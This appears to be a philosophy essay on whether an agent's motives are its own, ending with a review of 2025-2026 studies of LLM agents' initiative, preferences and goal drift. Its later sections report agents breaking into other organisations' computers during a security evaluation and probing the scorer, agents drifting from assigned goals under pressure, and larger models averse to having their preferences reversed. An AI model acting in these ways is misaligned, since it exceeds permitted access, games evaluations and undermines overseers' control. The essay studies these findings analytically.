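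But Beth might be grateful to the dean, because she would judge the file by the values he gave her. Christman's extra condition addresses this only if some part of her judgement is undamaged. She could still rely on her honesty and her love for her friends if the brainwashers changed only how she values work, but if they replaced everything, she would have no undistorted reflection left to consult. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Mele and Christman as "procedural" theorists and others, such as Frankfurt and Bratman, as "structural" ones, and argues that both approaches have difficulty with how people actually attribute autonomy.

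### The installation objection

If Beth's motives are not her own because somebody installed them, a programmed robot's motives may seem even less its own. The objection can be set out as follows:

1. An agent's top-level motivators come from its motivator generators.
2. Evolution, upbringing or a programmer built those generators, not the agent.
3. If something other than the agent built the source of a motivator, the motivator is not the agent's own.
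4. Therefore, the agent's top-level motivators are not its own.

An agent may later change its generators, as Kate did when she spent years among teachers. This weakens the second premise but does not remove the difficulty, because the earlier motivators that guided the change came from generators she did not build.

The third premise may draw support from a related claim in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction* (d'Inverno and Luck, 2012) that an agent cannot be truly autonomous if external sources provide its goals. But an agent can meet this condition with motivations that its designers chose, as the paper's factory robot does. Instead of giving a robot the goal of calling a doctor, for example, a programmer can make it care about people in distress, and that motivation can produce goals that neither the programmer nor the robot has thought of.

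The third premise would also deny autonomy to people. Nobody builds her own first generators, because she would need an earlier motivator to do so. If an objector accepts that nobody's motives are really her own, the word "own" no longer distinguishes Ann from Beth, or a person from a robot. To limit the objection to robots, the objector needs a relevant difference between deliberate design and both natural selection and upbringing. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Beaudoin treats evolution and design alike when he says that some affective mechanisms may be built in "by evolution or by human designers".

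A motive can be one's own even if someone else intended one to have it. Parents intend their children to become honest, and honesty can still be a child's own. So the designer's intentions do not by themselves distinguish the robot's motives from those that evolution produced without any intention. Mele imagined a more extreme case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do one particular thing thirty years later. Mele uses the case to examine an argument that determinism rules out free will, but it also bears on whether Ernie's motives are his own. Another man could have the same constitution, circumstances and life without anyone having planned him. He and Ernie would deliberate in exactly the same way, and neither could discover by examining himself whether he had been planned. Someone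 may still feel that Ernie is Diana's instrument, but it is hard to say what Ernie lacks that the other man has.

A more promising difference is whether the process overrides abilities the agent already has. Parents who explain to their daughter why lying is wrong engage her judgement, and she can argue with them. The dean's brainwashers gave Beth no such chance. But a newborn baby has no judgement for evolution or early upbringing to override, and neither does a robot that has never been switched on. Installing a robot's first motivators is therefore more like forming a baby's mind than like brainwashing Beth. Secretly rewriting the values of a robot that had already learned to assess them would be much closer to her case.

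Whether a motivator is one's own also depends on what the agent can do with it after acquiring it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines autonomy as including the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values and to revise them if there is reason to. The man whose parents taught him that divorce is wicked has this capacity even if his guilt persists. A robot lacks it for any rule it cannot examine. People cannot get rid of hunger, but they can decide how much weight to give it and fast for a day.

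Finally, a manufacturer may be able to keep changing a robot's motivators, whereas parents gradually lose the power to shape what their children want. That is a good reason to doubt that the robot governs itself, but the objection would no longer apply if the manufacturer gave up this power, because it concerns present control rather than the origin of the motivators.

### Norms that come from staying alive

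Some theorists of biology and artificial life think that robots lack something more basic, because nothing is at stake for them. A thermostat that fails to keep a room warm harms only the people in it, but a bacterium that fails to find food can no longer repair itself and falls apart. Food is therefore good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks. On this view, an agent's norms are its own only if they arise from the need to maintain itself under threat of breakdown.

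Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed this idea in *Defining Agency* (2009), which gives three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, as a bacterium does by producing its membrane.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium swims towards sugar, while a dead leaf only drifts.
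- *Normativity.* The system regulates those exchanges according to norms that it can meet or fail to meet, and the norms come from its own need to keep going.

Abel and colleagues used similar conditions to argue that agency depends on an observer's choices. A defender of the biological account can answer that a living cell makes its own boundary and that its death is not a matter of interpretation.

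In *Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal* (2007), Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo distinguished two things that researchers call autonomy. *Behavioural* autonomy is a system's ability to cope with a changing environment without outside help. *Constitutive* autonomy is its ability to produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual through its own processes. A robot that vacuums and recharges for a month unattended has a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy. Recharging keeps it running, but the robot does not make or repair its own parts, and after a year in a cupboard with a flat battery it could be recharged and carry on as before. A bacterium that stops repairing itself for long enough falls apart and cannot resume.

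People, however, have many ends unrelated to survival, such as collecting stamps, and some that threaten it. A hunger striker may starve for a cause that is plainly her own. The usual reply is that living things maintain more than their bodies. In later work, Barandiaran and Di Paolo extend the account to habits, which can sustain themselves much as a cell does. Playing the piano maintains the skill and interest that lead someone to play again, and both fade without practice. The hunger striker may be preserving her identity as a member of a movement at the expense of her body.

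This reply allows for human ends, but it also implies that the addict's craving is his own. Taking the drug strengthens his desire to take it again, and the habit would weaken if he stopped, so his addiction is a self-maintaining pattern too. To explain why his wish to stop has more authority, the biological account would need something like Watson's values or Bratman's policies.

The threat of breakdown also may not be necessary for a motivator to be one's own. Suppose a mother became indestructible overnight and no longer needed to eat, sleep or heal. Her love for her daughter would surely still be her own. A defender might reply that she formed that love while she was mortal, but then ownership depends on the love's history, not on a present need to maintain herself. The biological account is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how norms first arose than as a test that every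 motivator must pass.

### The vacuuming robot

Beaudoin's robot stops cleaning and forms the goal of summoning help when its owner collapses. The accounts differ over whether that goal is its own:

| Account | What the robot needs | Verdict on the robot as described |
|---|---|---|
| Origin inside the agent | A generator that creates the goal | The goal is its own |
| Frankfurt | A desire about which of its goals should move it | The example includes none, so the robot is a wanton |
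| Watson | A judgement that helping is worth more than cleaning | Unclear, because an alarm could produce the same behaviour |
| Bratman | A policy of treating the goal as a reason | Unclear, because a fixed rule is not necessarily a policy of the robot's |
| Sayre-McCord and Smith | A concern that stays stable under experience and reflection | Its own if the concern is stable, though this does not make the robot autonomous |
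| Mele | No process that bypassed its existing control over its values | Not ruled out, since a new robot had no such control |
| Christman | Acceptance of the goal on learning how it arose | No answer unless the robot can reflect on its history |
| Biological | A norm that comes from maintaining itself | The goal is not its own |

Suppose the robot also had meta-management that could inspect its generators. It finds the programmer's rule about collapsed owners and sees that the rule has sometimes led it to call an ambulance for someone doing yoga. It narrows the rule, judges that the concern behind it is worth keeping, and makes a policy of acting on that concern. The goal could then be the robot's own by Frankfurt's, Watson's, Bratman's and Christman's accounts, even though a programmer supplied the original rule. If the manufacturer secretly replaced the concern overnight with a devotion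 to selling cleaning products, the robot might endorse the new concern just as firmly, but it would be in Beth's position.

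## How present AI agents measure up

Beaudoin's vacuuming robot is imaginary, but developers now use large language models to build agents that do real work. In these agents, a program runs the model in a loop. The model writes text, the program treats some of it as commands to open a file, run code or send a message, and the results become part of the text that the model reads next. The task usually appears in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions at the start of that text.

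In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Beaudoin grants that many current systems derive subgoals well. They can break a task into steps, use tools, check their progress and recover from failures. But he distinguishes this from "a rich architecture of endogenous motivation", which would generate top-level goals, give them insistence and intensity, and reconcile them with the agent's other motivators. He cites no experiments, but one could test whether an agent does little of its own accord without a task, as it should if he is right.

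### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) let agents based on six models run for ten cycles, three times per model. Each agent ended a cycle by writing a note that became the starting point for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to an operator, who wrote only in reply. All 18 agents found something to do. Seven carried out projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

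One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, decided to build up a body of knowledge and chose ant colonies as its first topic, which nobody had suggested. It then proposed adding a repellent scent to search algorithms modelled on ants, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs. Each later goal served an earlier one.

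It is less clear that the goal at the top of this chain was the agent's own. The system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to "proactively choose what to explore", so the ant project may derive from an assigned goal of exploring. The choice of activity also depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation. A tendency with that origin could still be the agent's own, since people's tendencies also have outside causes. But ten cycles are too few to distinguish a lasting motivator from a habit of writing in a certain way, and Szeider used low-randomness settings, which tend to make repeated runs similar.

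In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents more to work on and saw much less initiative. They built four simulated public-service workplaces, including a hospital planning its wards and a city allocating a budget. Each was a folder of files with problems for the staff to resolve, such as a review awaiting a decision. Ten models worked in them for up to 50 turns per run. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task" or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. In other runs, it was a request to summarize the files or an instruction to look at them and see what needed doing.

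| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it wrote something or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| See what needs doing (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Summarise the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

In 80.3 per cent of the runs without a task, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the limit. The same models had written something or set themselves a task in 16.0 per cent of runs in an almost empty folder, so the problems in the folders made little difference.

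When told to see what needed doing, the nine models named at least one problem in 59 per cent of runs but worked on one in only 3.1 per cent. Detecting a condition that called for action rarely led to a goal that they acted on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model for this instruction, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

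The experiment may underestimate what the agents could do. They had no way to ask anyone a question, and in about a third of the runs without a task they said they needed an instruction. Nothing happened in the folders to prompt a goal, whereas Beaudoin's robot forms its goal because its owner collapses. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026, so the result for Sonnet 4.5 may be a better guide to stronger models.

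In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a limited budget, and counted an agent that used up its budget as dead. A timer woke the agents regularly. At first, almost all their messages were replies. The default system prompt included the line "You have no independent goals" and forbade them to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that did not follow a recent message from someone else then rose steeply.

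The old prompt may have suppressed a tendency the models already had, or the new one may have given them the goal of staying alive. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Removing the prohibition from some agents without giving them the new description would help to do so.

The agents did a great deal of work that nobody had assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. But none earned enough to support itself, and from May the researchers paid them 15 dollars a day. The first income an agent earned on its own was five dollars, for a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model good at solving problems people give it is "markedly weaker, left to itself" at finding and solving problems that matter to its own survival.

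Getting an agent to write down a task is easy. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* sets its own task as one step of its loop, so it always has one. To tell whether such a task is a motivator, we have to look at how it affects the agent's other choices.

### Consistent preferences, weak incentives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models rank outcomes consistently. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then assigned each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

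P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

These utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the woman's preferences among the hike, the dinner and the night shift. Larger models also chose the option with the highest utility more often when they answered open-ended questions, and the largest did so in over 60 per cent of cases. But the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they could not compare the two outcomes, so the method could easily miss gaps in a ranking. It also involved no deadlines, so it does not show whether an agent would save Baby 2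 before recharging Baby 5.

Even a consistent ranking may not motivate anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes experiments that offered models outcomes they "preferred" and measured the quality of their work. None of the models reliably worked better for an outcome it ranked higher. Telling them to make an effort did improve their work, so they had not already been doing their best. In Beaudoin's terms, the preferred outcomes seem to have little intensity, like a goal of losing weight that does not change what someone eats. A sceptic could add that a ranking is not a motivator at all if it affects only how a model answers questions about the ranking.

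But models' actions do follow some order. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. An agent's choices are therefore a better guide to its priorities than its own account of them.

### Keeping an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Four models each managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and emails and news reports then pressed it to seek profits instead. The main measure was

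drift = *φ*<sub>without pressure</sub> − *φ*<sub>with pressure</sub>

where *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents that had to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those that had to make profits. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything else reduced it considerably.

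Another version of the experiment tested whether an agent could suspend its goal of cutting emissions, seek profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then resume the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always resumed buying the right stocks, even after 64 rounds of seeking profits, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks left over from the profit-seeking phase than at buying the right new ones.

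To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so distance from the original instruction could not explain most of the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour.

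Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. These models hardly drifted in 30 rounds of pressure, but when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several adopted its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of the others identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) suggests that the models that kept the old goal may have been continuing a pattern rather than showing commitment. After training on examples, agents in that study increasingly persisted with unsuitable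 actions when the researchers replaced the task. Agents could also carry on without a usable task description, even when they acknowledged that requirements were missing. An agent committed to saving Little Nell would stop untying ropes once it believed she was safe, but one that was only continuing a pattern might not.

### Drift or revision?

An agent revises a goal when it assesses the goal and changes it as a result. It drifts when its behaviour moves away from the goal without such an assessment. Kate revised her career goal, whereas an agent that copies its earlier trades is drifting.

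The drift score does not distinguish an agent that has revised its goal from one that is copying its earlier trades. An agent that reads an email arguing that low profits will hurt pensioners, weighs the argument and decides that profits matter more has revised its goal, even if its employer objects, but it could get the same score as an agent that copied. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, worked better than blunt demands, so some of the drift they measured may have been a response to reasons. An experimenter could test this by keeping the email but deleting the record of earlier trades. The agent should still favor profits if it has revised its goal, but not if it was only copying those trades.

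Mazeika and colleagues looked at a deeper kind of revision by asking models to rank futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. This fits the argument that an agent will judge a change of goals by its current goals. But the models only ranked futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

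The *OpenLife* agents change texts that guide their later behaviour. A background process reviews each agent's actions and their outcomes and revises a file of policies, which the agent reads whenever it wakes. The agents also rewrite a description of who they are. Masumori and colleagues have not yet measured how well the policy revisions work.

### Long tasks and unassigned actions

How long an agent can work without supervision is a separate question from whether it has goals of its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. But people choose the tasks, so a longer horizon shows that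 a model can manage a longer chain of derived goals, not that it has top-level goals of its own. A two-year-old would fail all of these tasks, yet she has many top-level goals, including some that her parents oppose.

Developers make a similar distinction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, but under human supervision. These statements describe how the companies use their systems, which may be capable of more. A system that takes its priorities from people could also still have goals of its own, as a human intern does.

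In 2026, several AI agents went beyond their assignments, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers, but an unassigned action can still serve an assigned goal. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an attack by OpenAI agents during a security evaluation and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

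If the agents wanted to understand the scorer only so that they could complete the evaluation, that goal was derived. But training might have given them a general drive to score well on any task, which would be a top-level goal because it does not serve the task. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by using a scorer that gives high marks to a bad solution. An agent that wanted to do the task would choose the good solution even if it knew about the scorer's fault, while one that wanted a high score would choose the bad one.

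### Simulated or differently built?

On one reading, these agents only simulate motivation. A language model can write what a curious or frightened character would write, and the program turns some of that text into actions. Beaudoin similarly thinks a chatbot may simulate reflection in words without any stable way of monitoring itself. One of Szeider's experiments shows that such words may reveal little. He had each model take over the histories of all 18 agents and rate "its own" experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Given the same history, one model could choose a rating near the bottom of the scale and another a rating near the top.

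On the other reading, the agents have motivators in an unfamiliar form. By definition, a motivator must carry an evaluation and influence the agent, but the agent can store it anywhere, so a sentence in an *OpenLife* policy file could qualify. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models, so the evaluations are not only in the text. Inherited drift fits this reading too. If part of an agent's motivation is in the text it reads, a model that inherits the text will also inherit some of the motivation.

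Suppose a household robot's file says that it cares about its owner's safety. If the sentence only prompts the robot to play a part, it may talk about safety but ignore a gas leak that nobody has mentioned, and it may become careless after a few pages of careless behaviour in its history. If the sentence works as a motivator, the robot should form new subgoals in unfamiliar situations and sometimes put safety ahead of an assigned task. GPT-5.1's resistance to drift shows that a model can keep a goal despite contrary examples, but that goal was assigned.

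The evidence so far strongly supports Beaudoin's claim that present agents can derive subgoals. Most of the results also fit his second claim, that agents lack a rich source of top-level goals, but the support is weaker because initiative varies widely with the model and the prompt. A stronger test of this second claim would use a goal the agent had set itself. For example, when Szeider's o3 agent was halfway through its work on ants, he could have asked it to help with something else and removed the instruction to explore. If it had finished the other job and gone back to the ants, that would have been evidence against the claim.
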